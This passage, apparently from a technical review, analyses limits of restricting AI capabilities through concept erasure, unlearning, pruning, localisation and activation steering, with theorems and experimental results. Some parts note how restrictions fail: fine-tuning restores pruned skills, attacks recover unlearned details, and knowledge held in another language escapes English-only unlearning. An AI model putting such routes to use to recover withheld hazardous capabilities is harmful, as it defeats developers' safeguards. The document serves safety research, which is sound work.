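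| Obliviator, without profession labels | About 56% | Nonlinear |
| Obliviator, with profession labels | About 61% | Nonlinear |
| MUtE | 70.2% | Nonlinear |
| Simai and colleagues | About 74% | Nonlinear |

The figures for Obliviator come from the comparison by Simai and colleagues. The studies used different classifiers, so a gap of a few points between them means little. But within that comparison, a better method raised accuracy from about 56% to about 74% with the same leakage. Much of the accuracy loss that seemed to come from erasure itself was therefore due to the earlier method, and the same could be true of any trade-off that researchers have measured but not proved.

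An erasure method that defeats some nonlinear probes may still fail against others. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that no practical method can block every nonlinear probe without damaging the representation, unless the developer knows in detail how the data arose. In the worst case, the representation could hold the concept in encrypted form, and the method would have to remove information it couldn't detect.

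### Useful for one task and nothing else

The results so far concern a concept that the developer chooses in advance. *The Fundamental Limits of Least-Privilege Learning* (Stadler, Kulynych et al., 2024) examines the more ambitious goal of a representation that serves one task and reveals nothing else. In its motivating example, someone sends an online service a processed version of a photo so that the service can do its job without learning the person's race or sex.

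Some leakage is unavoidable because the answer to the task is itself informative. In the face data they used, for instance, the label "attractive" gives away something about a person's sex. Stadler and colleagues call this fundamental leakage and allow it. They then ask that Z add little to it. For every attribute S, the best possible guesses must satisfy

Pr[guess S correctly from Z and Y] / Pr[guess S correctly from Y] ≤ 2^γ,

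where Y is the task's true label. If γ is zero, Z reveals nothing beyond the label.

Their theorem assumes finitely many inputs and labels, and that every label has some chance of being correct for every input. Let the usefulness of Z be the base-2 logarithm of the factor by which it improves guesses about Y. Then any representation that satisfies the condition with a given γ has a usefulness of at most γ. If Z doubles a service's accuracy on the task, then for some attribute it at least doubles the accuracy of an adversary who already knows the label. The same limit holds if usefulness means the mutual information between Y and Z.

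The proof looks at the attribute that Z gives away most. The gain in guessing that attribute is the maximal leakage,

log₂ Σ_z max_x P(z|x),

where the sum runs over all values of Z and the maximum over all inputs. Learning Y could lower this number only by ruling out some inputs. By assumption no label rules out any input, so the maximal leakage stays the same. It is also at least as large as the usefulness of Z, since Y is one of the things an observer could try to guess.

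A small example shows what such an attribute can be. Two photos, a and b, are equally likely, and people label a as smiling 90% of the time and b 10% of the time. A user sends the photo itself, which raises the service's accuracy on the label from 50% to 90%, a factor of 1.8. The attribute is a tag from 0 to 9. Among the photos labelled as smiling, 90% are copies of a. Each of these gets a random tag from 1 to 9, and each copy of b gets the tag 0. All ten tags are then equally common, so someone who knows only the label guesses the tag correctly 10% of the time. Someone who also sees the photo is always right about b and right one time in nine about a, so 20% of the time overall. For the photos labelled as not smiling, a and b swap roles. Seeing the photo therefore doubles the accuracy on the tag, which is more than the factor of 1.8 for the label.

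Nobody would care about that tag, and the theorem guarantees only that something leaks, not that the leak does harm. Stadler and colleagues' experiments are more worrying because they involved ordinary attributes. They used 13,143 photos of faces and tried 12 attributes in turn as the task. Each time, the network's representation improved guesses about at least one other attribute by more than it improved guesses about the task. When they trained the network to hide the attribute that leaked most, another one leaked more.

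The theorem's assumption about labels fails when the input determines the label with certainty. In that case, a representation consisting of the label alone is useful and reveals nothing else. Exam questions with an answer key fit this exception, while open-ended requests, where people disagree about what counts as a good answer, fit the theorem better.

An attribute that people do care about can cause a related conflict if it correlates with the task. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied 19,237 chest X-rays. The task was to detect a collapsed lung, and the attribute to hide was the presence of a chest tube, which doctors insert to treat the condition. A collapsed lung appeared in 88% of the images with a tube and 11% of those without.

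Even if the tube made no difference to the mean representation among patients with the same diagnosis, the mean for images with tubes would be close to that for collapsed lungs, and the mean for images without tubes would be close to that for healthy lungs. A linear probe could therefore tell the two groups apart. LEACE prevents this by making the overall means equal, but He and colleagues prove that it must then either lose the linear signal for the diagnosis or leave the tube detectable among patients with the same diagnosis. In their tests, it reduced accuracy on the diagnosis and also left tubes detectable. A variant that makes the means equal only within each diagnosis recovered most of the lost accuracy. It still allows a tube to be guessed from the diagnosis, which the recipient could have done anyway.

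Hazardous virology and ordinary biology are correlated in much the same way. An eraser that removes all information about the hazardous topic would also distort the biology the developer wants to keep.

### From information to capability

The principle that processing can't create information applies unchanged to language models. If Z contains no information about A, no later layer can recover A from Z, whatever its weights. But later layers also read the vectors of other tokens, so the eraser has to cover every path by which information about A could reach them. Erasing A from each vector separately may not be enough, because two vectors can each be independent of A and still reveal it in combination. Someone with access to the weights can also run the model without the eraser, so this kind of erasure suppresses the information rather than removing it from the model.

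A more serious mismatch is that the adversary in these theorems is trying to find out A, whereas someone who asks a model about hazardous virology already knows the topic. In the example with eight representations, z3 could stand for x3 or x7, but anyone who knows that the question was hazardous can tell that it was x3. The same is true of every eraser that reaches the ceiling, because reaching it requires that Z and A together determine X. The reconstruction network of Simai and colleagues recovers X from Z and A, and so does MUtE when it runs a transformation backwards. An employer may want an eraser that hides gender and keeps the rest of a job application, but one that hides the topic of a virology question and keeps all its details is close to the opposite of what a developer wants.

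The developer could restrict the capability better by erasing the details of hazardous questions than by erasing the topic. The eraser could merge x1 to x4 into a single value and leave x5 to x8 unchanged. Z would then reveal the topic completely, but hazardous questions would be indistinguishable from one another, and harmless ones would keep both of their bits. The bound H(X|A) therefore does not measure this restriction's collateral damage. Harmless questions lose nothing here because no representation belongs to both topics. A question about growing a live vaccine might well belong to both, and merging it with the hazardous ones would harm legitimate work. This eraser is in effect a filter, and it has the same difficulty with borderline requests as other filters.

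The developer could instead treat the correct answer as the attribute to erase, but mutual information doesn't measure whether a model can work that answer out. The question "What is 17 × 23?" fully determines the answer, 391, so the text contains all the information about the answer whether or not the model can multiply. An eraser would have to destroy the question to reduce the mutual information to zero. Usable information, as defined by Xu and colleagues, comes closer to measuring capability, but processing can increase it, so the proof of the ceiling doesn't apply to it.

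Counting the surviving bits also doesn't show whether the rest of the network can use them. Any reversible scrambling of a representation preserves all its information, but later layers were trained on the original arrangement. When Saillenfest erased gender from a set of word vectors, similarity between words still matched human judgements as well as before, with a correlation of 0.71 against 0.70. Yet only 19% of each word's nearest neighbours were the same. A new classifier can learn the new arrangement, as the ones that predicted professions did, but an already trained model can't adapt without more training.

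Belrose and colleagues used LEACE to erase parts of speech, such as noun and verb, from the input to every layer of several language models, leaving the rest of each model unchanged. They fitted the erasers one layer at a time because each edit changes the input to later layers. A part-of-speech tag holds at most slightly more than four bits of information. But in the LLaMA model with 7 billion parameters, erasing it raised the loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while erasing the same number of random directions left the loss at 0.69. A predictor that uses only the frequency of each token would have a loss of 2.90. The model lost almost half its advantage over that predictor because so much of the model's other processing relied on part-of-speech information.

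## Why abilities overlap inside a network and what overlap costs

Any model that handles language well would probably get worse, as LLaMA did, after losing information about parts of speech, because that overlap comes from language itself. Other overlaps are accidental. For example, a network might use some of the same neurons for virology and cooking only because of the random weights it had when training began.

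Entanglement is the degree to which two capabilities share representations, processing or parameters. The term covers both cases, but they call for different responses. When two tasks need the same knowledge, removing it harms both, whatever the method. Better training could in principle have separated unrelated things that a network merely stored together, and restricting one would then do less harm to the other.

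Growing a live vaccine uses knowledge that other tasks also use. *FaithUn* (Yang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways unlearning goes wrong when knowledge is interconnected. It leaves behind linked facts that it should have removed, or it erases facts unrelated to the target.

Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026), in *Value Entanglement*, found an overlap between grammatical and moral judgment that the tasks do not need. They asked language models to rate sentences for grammar and, separately, for moral goodness. Across 68 sentences, the correlation between the two ratings was 0.05 for people and 0.46 for Qwen2.5-7B, a small model with public weights. On a grammar scale from −10 to 10, Qwen gave −3.77 to a grammatically flawless sentence about abandoning one's children at a rest stop, and 9.29 to one about paying for clean water. In two commercial models, GPT-5.4 nano and Gemini 2.5 Flash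 Lite, morality had almost no influence on the grammar ratings, so judging grammar can't require the overlap.

### More features than dimensions

A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, such as "this text is in French" or "this concerns a virus". A feature often corresponds to a direction, and the activation vector moves along it when the property is present. In a space of 1,000 dimensions, at most 1,000 directions can be perpendicular to one another, and a language model probably needs far more features than that.

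According to the superposition hypothesis, networks represent more features than they have neurons by letting the features' directions overlap slightly. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage et al., 2022) developed the idea using very small networks. The arrangement works as long as few features are active at once, because then they seldom interfere. It also means that features can't all line up with individual neurons, so a developer can't simply find the virology neurons and switch them off.

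The cost of an overlap follows from school geometry. Suppose a developer deletes a direction v, a vector of length 1, from every activation vector h:

h′ = h − (h·v)v.

Let u be the direction of another feature, also of length 1, and θ the angle between u and v. The deletion takes away the part of u that lies along v, which is a share

(u·v)² = cos² θ

of its squared length. A later layer that reads the feature by projecting onto u loses the same share of its signal.

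The squared cosines between u and any 1,000 perpendicular axes add up to 1, so if u has no particular relation to v, it loses 0.1% on average. If the cosine between u and v is 0.5 (an angle of 60 degrees), u loses 25%.

A capability as broad as virology is unlikely to fit in one direction. In a space of 1,000 dimensions, deleting 100 perpendicular directions removes 10% of an unrelated feature's squared length on average. A related feature can lose much more, even if it overlaps only slightly with each direction. A feature with a cosine of 0.1 to each of the 100 directions loses 1% of its squared length to each, so deleting them all removes it completely.

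Utility should therefore survive if the target takes up few directions compared with the width of the network, and if the retained features are nearly perpendicular to those directions. We can't tell from the geometry how much loss the later layers can tolerate. They could make up for a 25% drop by amplifying the remaining signal by a third, but only if someone trained them to.

Superposition makes some loss to other features unavoidable when one feature is deleted. Suppose a network represents 10,000 features as vectors of length 1 in 1,000 dimensions. Deleting one feature's direction removes at least 10,000/1,000 = 10 units of total squared length, averaged over the choice of feature. One unit belongs to the deleted feature and at least nine belong to the others. If nine units were spread evenly, each of the other features would lose about 0.09% of its squared length, which would hardly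 matter. But the loss could also be concentrated in 36 closely related features, each losing a quarter of its squared length.

There is some reason to expect the uneven case. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) note in *On the creation of narrow AI* that several studies have found that features with similar functions are also geometrically similar. The features closest to those for hazardous virology would then be the ones a vaccine researcher needs.

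An overlap can also be a flaw whose removal improves other abilities. Cho and colleagues found a direction v for moral goodness in Qwen2.5-7B. Deleting the part of each activation h that lay along it, by subtracting (h·v)v, had no reliable effect, so they reversed that part by subtracting 2(h·v)v. The model's moral judgements got worse, as intended, but its estimates of what objects were worth improved, and at the best layer their correlation with real prices rose from 0.20 to 0.55. Grammar ratings also improved, and ratings of unrelated properties, such as the size of animals, did not change. Removing an overlap therefore doesn't always harm the retained capabilities, though a gain can't be counted on when the shared content is real biology.

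### Skills built from other skills

In a large language model, it is hard to tell which tasks need the same knowledge, so Michaud and colleagues built an artificial task in which they could decide this themselves.

The input is a string of zeros and ones. The first few are control bits and the rest are task bits. Each control bit has its own small group of task bits, and no two groups overlap. In a simple task, one control bit is on, and the network has to determine whether that bit's group contains an odd or an even number of ones. In a composite task, several control bits are on, and the network has to count the ones in all their groups together.

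The main experiment used four groups of four bits, so the composite task covered 16 bits. Michaud and colleagues trained 40 networks, each from a different random start, on the four simple tasks and the composite one. Within two billion examples, 27 of them had learned the composite task, and most of those needed only about a tenth of that number. They trained another 40 networks on the composite task alone, and none had learned it after two billion examples.

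The likely reason is that the composite answer can be built from the simple ones. If the four groups contain 3, 2, 1 and 4 ones, the simple answers are odd, even, odd and even. Two odd answers make the total even (3 + 2 + 1 + 4 = 10). A network that has learned the simple tasks only has to combine four answers, while one that hasn't has to learn a rule about 16 bits at once. A second hidden layer leaves room for a combining step, and networks with two hidden layers learned faster than networks of about the same size with one. Composition can't be the full explanation, because the simple tasks also helped the networks with a single hidden layer.

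Because the composite skill depends on the simple ones, a developer who deleted the simple skills would expect to lose it too, but deleting only the composite skill could leave the simple ones intact. If hazardous virology is largely a combination of ordinary biological skills, a developer might be able to remove it and keep the model useful for ordinary biology. However, anyone who fine-tuned the restricted model would start with all the component skills. Michaud and colleagues call their task "fairly contrived" and don't know how strong the effect is in practice. They point out that self-driving cars don't need to learn from a broad collection of text.

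Their next experiment examined overlap that the tasks do not require. They trained networks on two families of tasks, each with three simple tasks on three bits and a composite task on nine. The families shared no task bits, so the tasks allowed a network to use separate neurons for each family.

Michaud and colleagues then tried to keep one family's composite task and remove the other's by pruning, or deleting neurons. They removed each neuron in turn, measured how much the loss on the wanted task changed, and deleted the neurons that mattered least. Performance on the wanted task soon fell, because ordinary training doesn't prepare a network to work well with neurons missing. A short round of training on the wanted task, too short to learn it from nothing, restored its accuracy. But even when they pruned as far as they could while still getting the wanted task back to 98%, a little training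 often brought back part of the unwanted task too. Some neurons mattered to both families, so this kind of pruning tended to keep them.

How much of the unwanted ability came back depended heavily on the network's random initialization. In some networks, the same procedure removed it permanently. The data and tasks were identical, so they can't explain the difference. This is the best evidence here that some entanglement is accidental, at least in tiny networks.

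Extra training could also undo it. Michaud and colleagues continued training on the wanted task with a penalty on the weights,

λ Σ_g √(sum of the squared weights in group g),

where each group g consists of all the weights into and out of one neuron, and λ sets the strength. The penalty pulls on a group with the same force however small its weights have become, so it can push a whole neuron to zero, while neurons that the task needs resist. After 10,000 steps, the researchers could prune more neurons without harming the wanted task, and they could no longer recover the unwanted one at any level of pruning.

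A developer can't apply this result directly to the virology example. The penalty removes everything that the chosen task doesn't use, which suits someone who wants to keep one skill and lose the rest. To lose only virology, the developer would need training data that represents all the thousands of other skills the network should keep.

The same study also tested Llama-3.2-1B, a real language model, with Python code as the task to keep. Deleting the components that seemed least relevant to Python worked no better, after some recovery training, than deleting components at random. This suggests that the model has no distinct set of Python neurons. However, the study estimated relevance with a shortcut, and for one of the two kinds of component deleted, the estimates had almost no correlation with the true effect. The study also didn't test the pruned models on anything except Python, so it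 doesn't show how far other skills survived.

### Varying the entanglement of a language model

If entanglement increases the damage a restriction does to other abilities, the same restriction should do less damage to a less entangled model. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt, 2026) tested this with six language models of 254 million parameters, all trained on the same English Wikipedia articles. Earlier studies had varied the data or the unlearning method, which made it hard to isolate the effect of the model's structure.

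The researchers varied the entanglement using selective gradient masking, a training method that steers what the model learns from biology articles into a small set of weights. They trained one model without masking and the others with masking for the last 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of training steps, or for all of them. They then used three measures of how far apart each model's final-layer representations of biology articles were from those of other articles. On all three, the separation grew as masking increased, with the largest increase between 40% and 60%.

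Wybitul and colleagues then applied three standard unlearning methods to each model, none of which used information about how the model had been trained. One method raises the loss on biology text while keeping it low on other text. Another pushes the weights away from their original values while training on the other text. The third, RMU, scrambles the activations on biology text. They compared the models when the loss on biology had risen by 0.4, which makes perplexity about 1.5 times as high as before.

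| Unlearning method | Loss added on non-biology text, most entangled model compared with the least entangled ones |
|---|---|
| Raising the loss on biology | About 4 times as much |
| Moving the weights away | About 1.3 times as much |
| RMU | About 4 times as much |

The result for moving the weights away is weak because the error ranges overlap. RMU did very little harm to the other text in any of the models, so its fourfold difference is between small amounts of harm, and one lightly masked model did about as well as the heavily masked ones. Still, the effect was in the same direction for all three methods.

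Medicine, chemistry and earth science are closer to the difficult part of the virology example. The unlearning methods did nothing to protect these subjects, and performance on them fell more than on distant ones. Less entangled models again did better under the first two methods, but the pattern was unclear for RMU.

Wybitul and colleagues are cautious about claiming causation because they could not change entanglement by itself. They changed the training procedure, which changed entanglement and may also have changed other things, such as where the knowledge is stored, since the masking was designed to concentrate biology in particular weights. The study also trained only one model at each level of masking, and it measured loss on biology text, not how quickly fine-tuning could restore the knowledge. Even so, the experiment rules out differences in data or unlearning method as the explanation.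 It also shows that training can reduce the damage a later restriction does to other abilities, so part of that damage in an ordinary model isn't inherent in the subject.

### A lower bound for image generators

None of these experiments shows how small the damage could be under the best possible method. *You Can't Have It Both Ways* (Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues, 2026) tries to prove a minimum for this damage in programs that generate images from text. Its running example is stopping such a program from drawing horses while still letting it draw donkeys.

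They record the activations that each prompt produces at one layer, halfway through the generation of an image. The activations for all prompts that lead to pictures of horses form a region, as do those for donkeys, castles and so on. Each region also includes a margin around its points. The theorem uses four quantities:

- κ (kappa) is the share of the target region's volume that lies inside the regions of other concepts. It is 0 for a concept with no overlap and 1 for one that others cover completely.
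- ε is the highest probability, over all prompts, that the restricted program still draws the target.
- L limits how sharply the output can respond to the activations. If the activations move by a distance d, the probability of drawing a given concept changes by at most L·d.
- γ is the collateral damage, measured as the average distance by which the restriction moves the activations for prompts about other concepts.

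The result is

γ ≥ κ(1 − ε)/L.

A prompt that always produced a horse must now do so with probability at most ε, so that probability has dropped by at least 1 − ε. The probability can change by at most L times the distance the activations move, so the activations must have moved by at least (1 − ε)/L. Other concepts share a part κ of the region, so their activations move as well.

For horses, Wang and colleagues estimated κ at 0.81, and their measurements gave L ≈ 0.174. If the program may still draw a horse 5% of the time, then

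γ ≥ 0.81 × 0.95 / 0.174 ≈ 4.4.

The minimum for castles, where κ is 0.27, is about 1.5, measured as distance between activations. One restriction method, TRUST, moved the activations for horse prompts by 15.8 on average, those for ponies, donkeys and deer by 8.8, and those for castles and cars by 3.1.

The proof relies on several assumptions, some of them doubtful. It needs the limit L to hold between the original program and the restricted one, but Wang and colleagues measured L only by changing prompts within the original. A filter on the finished image would remove every horse without moving any activations, so L can't be a fixed property of the program at the chosen layer. The theorem also assumes that a successful restriction moves the target's activations by some minimum distance. Wang and colleagues checked that six methods did move them, but a restriction that acts after that layer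 doesn't have to.

The bound also relies on an assumption stated only in the full proof, that at least a share κ of all prompts about other concepts produce activations in the part of the target region that other concepts share. This doesn't follow from the definition of κ. Suppose there are 100 other concepts, and five horse-like ones cover 81% of the horse region while the other 95 lie elsewhere. Then at most 5% of the prompts about other concepts produce activations in the horse region, and the guaranteed average movement is at most 0.05 × 0.95 / 0.174, or about 0.3 instead of 4.4. Wang and colleagues justify the assumption by supposing that prompts spread evenly over each concept's region, but even then it fails in this example. The bound is therefore more believable for the target's close neighbours than for everything else the program can draw.

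Finally, a movement of activations isn't the same as a loss of utility. A donkey's activations may shift while the donkey still looks fine. The researchers therefore also counted pictures. They applied 13 methods to the image generator Stable Diffusion v1.4, each with up to five targets: dogs, bears, horses, cats and castles. A separate program then judged what each image showed. These are the averages for six of the methods:

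| Method | How it works | Target missing when the prompt names it | Neighbours still drawn, relative to the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | Edits weights by formula | 80.6% | 88.6% |
| SEOT | Changes the prompt's representation | 82.6% | 85.1% |
| TRUST | Fine-tunes selected neurons | 94.2% | 76.4% |
| AdvUnlearn | Fine-tunes against hostile prompts | 98.5% | 71.5% |
| SLD | Guides the image while it forms | 99.6% | 58.8% |
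| STEREO | Fine-tunes against hostile prompts | 99.8% | 18.0% |

None of the 13 methods averaged both above 90% in the third column and above 80% in the fourth. The gentler methods also failed more often when a prompt hinted at the target without naming it, for example by mentioning a jockey at a racetrack. The model still drew the target in 24.5% of such cases with SEOT and 3.5% with STEREO.

The damage increased with overlap. STEREO preserved 32% of the neighbours when it erased castles and under 2% when it erased dogs, the target with the highest κ. Erasing dogs moved the neighbours' activations 3.4 times as far as erasing castles did, close to the predicted 3.3, which is the ratio of the two κ values. Wang and colleagues made the same calculation for four other methods, which fit the prediction less well.

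Much of the damage nevertheless comes from the method. AdvUnlearn removed castles from every picture whose prompt named them and kept 83% of the neighbours, while STEREO kept 32%. SEOT removed 98% of castles and kept 98% of the neighbours. Snakes were the only other target for which any tested method passed both the 90% and the 80% marks, and they had the second-lowest κ of the ten targets in the study. κ is therefore useful as a warning, because a developer can estimate it before restricting anything. But the estimate depends on the step at which it is measured. For castles, it is 0.27 at step 25 of the 50 that make an image and 0.77 at step 10.

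### Whether the bound applies to language models

If a request about vaccines and a request about weapons put a network into the same internal state, no later step that depends only on that state can treat them differently. A restriction that acts on the state will therefore affect both requests or neither.

These numbers don't carry over to language models, however. Nobody in this line of work has measured L or κ for one, and there is no single activation vector to measure, because a language model computes one for every token at every layer. Two requests can produce similar vectors at one token and layer but different vectors at another. Deciding whether an answer shows a capability for virology is also harder than deciding whether a picture shows a horse.

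Another reason for caution is that Wang and colleagues couldn't test the predicted relationship on FLUX, a newer image generator, because the nearest equivalent of κ was close to 1 even for unrelated concepts. FLUX processes text and image together in shared attention layers, which makes it closer in design to a language model than Stable Diffusion is. Erasing dogs, cats or castles still damaged neighbouring concepts, which FLUX then drew with only about 36% to 41% of its earlier accuracy, compared with at least 95% for unrelated concepts.

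For language models, then, the theorem is more useful for explaining why neighbouring abilities are damaged than for calculating the minimum damage. The experiment with six models by Wybitul and colleagues is more direct evidence, although it can't rule out that a better method would have avoided the damage.

### Finding where an ability is stored

A developer who can't retrain the model might still limit the damage by finding the weights that hold the target capability and changing only those. Researchers call this localisation, and they disagree about how well it works.

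In *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) ran controlled experiments to test the assumption that modifying specific parameters is an effective way to remove unwanted knowledge. They concluded that it "does not hold", so confining a change to the parameters that a localisation method selects does not by itself show that the removal was effective.

Other work reports gains from localised methods. *Improved Localized Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Memorization* (Torkzadehmahani, 2025) presents DEL, a method that selects the parameters that seem critical for the unwanted examples and fine-tunes only those on the data to be kept. DEL achieved better trade-offs between unlearning and accuracy than earlier methods. The two findings are compatible, because changing fewer weights may well do less damage to other abilities even if the unwanted knowledge isn't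 stored in those weights.

The disagreement may also depend on what a localisation method looks for. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) distinguishes two stages in recalling a fact, such as which sport an athlete plays. Certain layers add the fact to the activations at the lookup stage, and later layers turn it into an answer at the extraction stage. A method that traces which components affect the output may find the extraction stage. Disabling that stage would leave the fact in the activations, where an attacker could look for another way to get it out. The paper therefore hypothesises that edits should target the lookup stage. If an attempt at localisation fails, the developer might only have found the wrong stage.

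This is hard to settle because nobody knows where an ordinary model stores a given fact. Grading one localisation method against another shows only whether the two agree. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by choosing the location themselves. They further trained two language models, with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, on general text mixed with phone numbers, email addresses and other details of invented people. They divided these people into six groups and let the text about each group change only its own randomly chosen 5% of the eligible weights, while the general text could change all of them.

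Boglioni and colleagues then used existing unlearning methods to try to remove three of the groups and keep the other three. The methods did well when judged by the models' outputs, but they were highly imprecise about which weights they changed, and attacks could bring the details back. When the researchers supplied the true location of the details, even a simple method erased them thoroughly and withstood the attacks.

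Hong, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces*, reached a similar conclusion without planting anything. They identified parameter vectors that seemed to encode particular concepts in two language models. Existing unlearning methods barely changed these vectors and mostly suppressed their effect while the model ran, whereas directly destroying the vectors removed the knowledge.

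Knowing which weights hold the target knowledge seems to help unlearning a great deal, but current methods usually miss them. A broad capability may not have a specific location at all. The phone number of an invented person has little to do with anything else a model knows, and LACUNA used separate weights by design for the groups to be erased and the groups to be kept. Hazardous virology, however, shares content with the rest of biology, and ordinary training does not confine it to separate weights.

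### The same knowledge in several places

Tasks that need the same knowledge don't always share it inside the network. Howe and Wingate (2026), in *Language models struggle with compartmentalization*, gave small language models English text in up to eight codes. Each code had its own token for every word or piece of a word, but the kind of English was the same. A model could have learned English once and applied it to every code.

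The models mostly didn't learn a solution shared across the codes. With eight codes, one model needed five times as much training to reach a given loss as it did with a single code, and its final loss was worse. Most of the models showed this disadvantage even after they had learned to translate between the codes almost perfectly. The disadvantage disappeared when Howe and Wingate gave matching tokens the same starting values in every code, so a shared solution was possible, but ordinary training from random values hadn't found it.

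The effect was milder in real languages. Models with 87 million to 620 million parameters that learned English and Chinese together did only slightly better than models forced to keep the two vocabularies separate. In another test, a model learned facts about 15,000 invented people from both biographies and question-and-answer pairs. The two formats held the same facts but competed for the model's capacity. When tested on biographies, a model trained only on biographies could complete 83.8% of the facts, while one trained on both formats could complete only 18.8%.

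These models were small, the bilingual ones had little training, and most of the results come from single runs. Larger models may merge more of what they learn, but Howe and Wingate cite a study in which frontier models, answering without extended reasoning, consistently failed to recall facts in one language when Wikipedia contains those facts only in another.

Separate copies would make some restrictions easier to apply, because changing one copy need not affect the others, but they would also make restrictions easier to get around. If a model has learned some virology separately from English papers and from Chinese ones, unlearning with English texts might leave the Chinese copy untouched, and a test of English exam questions wouldn't detect it.

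## Steering a model's internal activations

Steering adds a fixed vector to a model's activations while it runs, at a strength the developer chooses. Raising the strength increases the effect on the target behaviour but also disturbs everything else the model does. *Tradeoffs Between Alignment and Helpfulness in Language Models with Steering Methods* (Wolf, Wies and colleagues, 2024) proves a bound on each effect.

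### How to build a steering vector

Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, analyse a common recipe, which starts from two sets of contrasting texts. To make a model withhold hazardous virology, a developer could collect a few hundred dangerous questions and write two answers to each, one that declines and one that explains. The developer runs all these texts through the model, records the activations at one layer, averages each set and subtracts:

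v = mean activation for declining answers − mean activation for explaining answers.

Subtracting the averages mostly cancels out whatever the two sets share, such as the subject of the questions. Suppose activations had only two dimensions, and the averages were (4, 2) for declining and (1, 2) for explaining. Then the difference, v, is (3, 0). If a new request produces the activation (2, 5) and the strength is 0.5, adding 0.5v changes the activation to (3.5, 5), and the model continues from there. A negative strength would push the model towards explaining.

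The developer also has to choose which layer to steer. In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) built and tested a separate vector for every layer of four models, then kept the layer where steering changed the behaviour most. The best layers were 35% to 52% of the way through the network in two Llama models and Mistral 7B, and 63% to 70% in Qwen2.5 7B.

Wolf and colleagues use a slightly different method. They subtract the activations within each pair and take the direction along which these differences are largest on average. They scale this vector to length 1, multiply it by the strength r, and add the result at each layer in a range.

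Both versions apply the same steering to every request, whether it concerns viruses or tax law. Any harm to answers on unrelated questions therefore matters as much as the effect on dangerous ones.

### A minimum for the effect on behaviour

Wolf and colleagues score every possible answer to a request as +1 if it is aligned and −1 if it is misaligned. In the virology example, an answer that gives dangerous instructions would score −1. The behaviour score of the model is the average, or the probability of an aligned answer minus the probability of a misaligned one. Call it B₀ without steering. Their first theorem is

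behaviour score at strength r ≥ tanh(Δλr + arctanh B₀).

tanh is an S-shaped curve that rises from −1 to 1, and arctanh is its inverse, so the formula gives B₀ at r = 0. The constant λ is the distance the model's final representation moves for each unit of r. For each unit the final representation moves, the readout's score for every aligned answer must gain at least the margin Δ on its score for every misaligned answer.

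If B₀ is −0.5, so that a quarter of the answers are aligned, and Δλ is 1, the guaranteed score rises to 0.42 at r = 1 (at least 71% of answers aligned) and 0.90 at r = 2 (at least 95%).

The proof uses the fact that a model turns scores into probabilities by exponentiating them. If every aligned answer gains at least Δλr on every misaligned one, the ratio of aligned to misaligned probability grows by a factor of at least e^(Δλr). In the example, the ratio starts at 1 to 3. At r = 2 it is at least e²/3, or about 2.5 to 1, which corresponds to a behaviour score of 0.42. The theorem's bound reaches that score at r = 1. The published proof ends with Δλ/2 where the theorem has Δλ. With Δλ/2, the curve has the same shape but takes twice the strength to reach a given score.

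The assumption about the margin matters more than this slip. It requires a linear rule in the last layer that separates all aligned answers from all misaligned ones, and steering has to push in the matching direction. Wolf and colleagues also prove a version that allows some exceptions. Suppose the misaligned answers on the aligned side start with a thousandth of the aligned answers' probability, and gain on them by 1 for each unit of steering strength r. The guarantee, lowered by 0.1, then holds only up to a strength of about 3.9, because steering amplifies the exceptions too. The claim that strong enough steering can overcome any hostile prompt therefore holds only if there are no exceptions.

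Longer answers also need stronger steering, since every token has to be aligned. With the same constants, guaranteeing a score of 0.9 over a 100-token answer requires r ≈ 8.7.

### A ceiling on helpfulness

The second theorem concerns questions unrelated to the steered behaviour. Helpfulness here is the probability that the model gives the correct answer, and P₀ is its value without steering. The theorem is

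helpfulness at strength r ≤ P₀ / (P₀ + (1 − P₀) · α(1 − ε)(1 + λ²σ²β²r²/2)).

The proof looks only at the T most probable tokens, which together hold a share 1 − ε of the probability. Ten tokens typically cover about 90%. The other symbols describe how steering disturbs their scores:

- λ is again the distance the final representation moves per unit of r.
- σ is the standard deviation of the change in a token's score for each unit of that distance. The theorem assumes that these changes are random.
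- β measures, in units of σ, how far the wrong answers typically move away from the correct one. Some wrong answers gain on it and others fall behind. β is the smaller of the average gain and the average loss.
- α depends on how the wrong answers' probability divides between those that gain and those that fall behind. It is the smaller part as a share of the whole.

Take P₀ = 0.9, ε = 0.1 and λσβ = 0.5. The table puts the two theorems side by side, with the behaviour constants from before:

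| Strength r | Behaviour score, at least | Helpfulness, at most (α = 1) | Helpfulness, at most (α = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.50 | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 0.42 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.43 | 0.60 |

The column for α = 1 shows the formula at its strictest, but no real question has an α above 0.5, because the smaller of two parts is never more than half of the whole.

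A small example shows where the r² comes from. Suppose the correct answer has probability 0.5 and two wrong answers have 0.25 each. Steering raises the score of one wrong answer by x and lowers the other's by x. The probability of the correct answer falls to 0.495 at x = 0.2 and to 0.481 at x = 0.4, so doubling x makes the drop about four times as large. This happens because the two changes nearly cancel, leaving only the effect of the exponential's curvature. If steering instead raised both wrong answers' scores by x, the probability would fall to 0.450 and then 0.401, roughly in proportion to x. The slow initial decline therefore depends on the assumption that steering doesn't systematically favour wrong or right answers.

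Wolf and colleagues conclude that weak steering is a good trade-off, since the benefit grows in proportion to r and the harm in proportion to r². Halving the strength would halve the benefit and reduce the harm by three quarters. However, the second theorem only sets an upper limit on performance. It proves that strong steering must do harm, but it allows weak steering to do any amount of harm, including none. With α = 0.5, the limit stays above the original 0.90 until r reaches about 3.1. Experiments are needed to determine whether weak steering is safe.

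The theorem also does not cover every question. It requires at least one wrong answer that gains on the correct one and at least one that falls behind, which happens with probability 1 − 2/T, where T is the number of candidate answers. This probability is 80% for ten likely tokens and 50% for four exam options. In the remaining cases, steering pushes the correct answer up the most or the least. At very high strengths, the model picks whichever option the vector pushes up the most, so its average accuracy on a four-option test drops to 25%.

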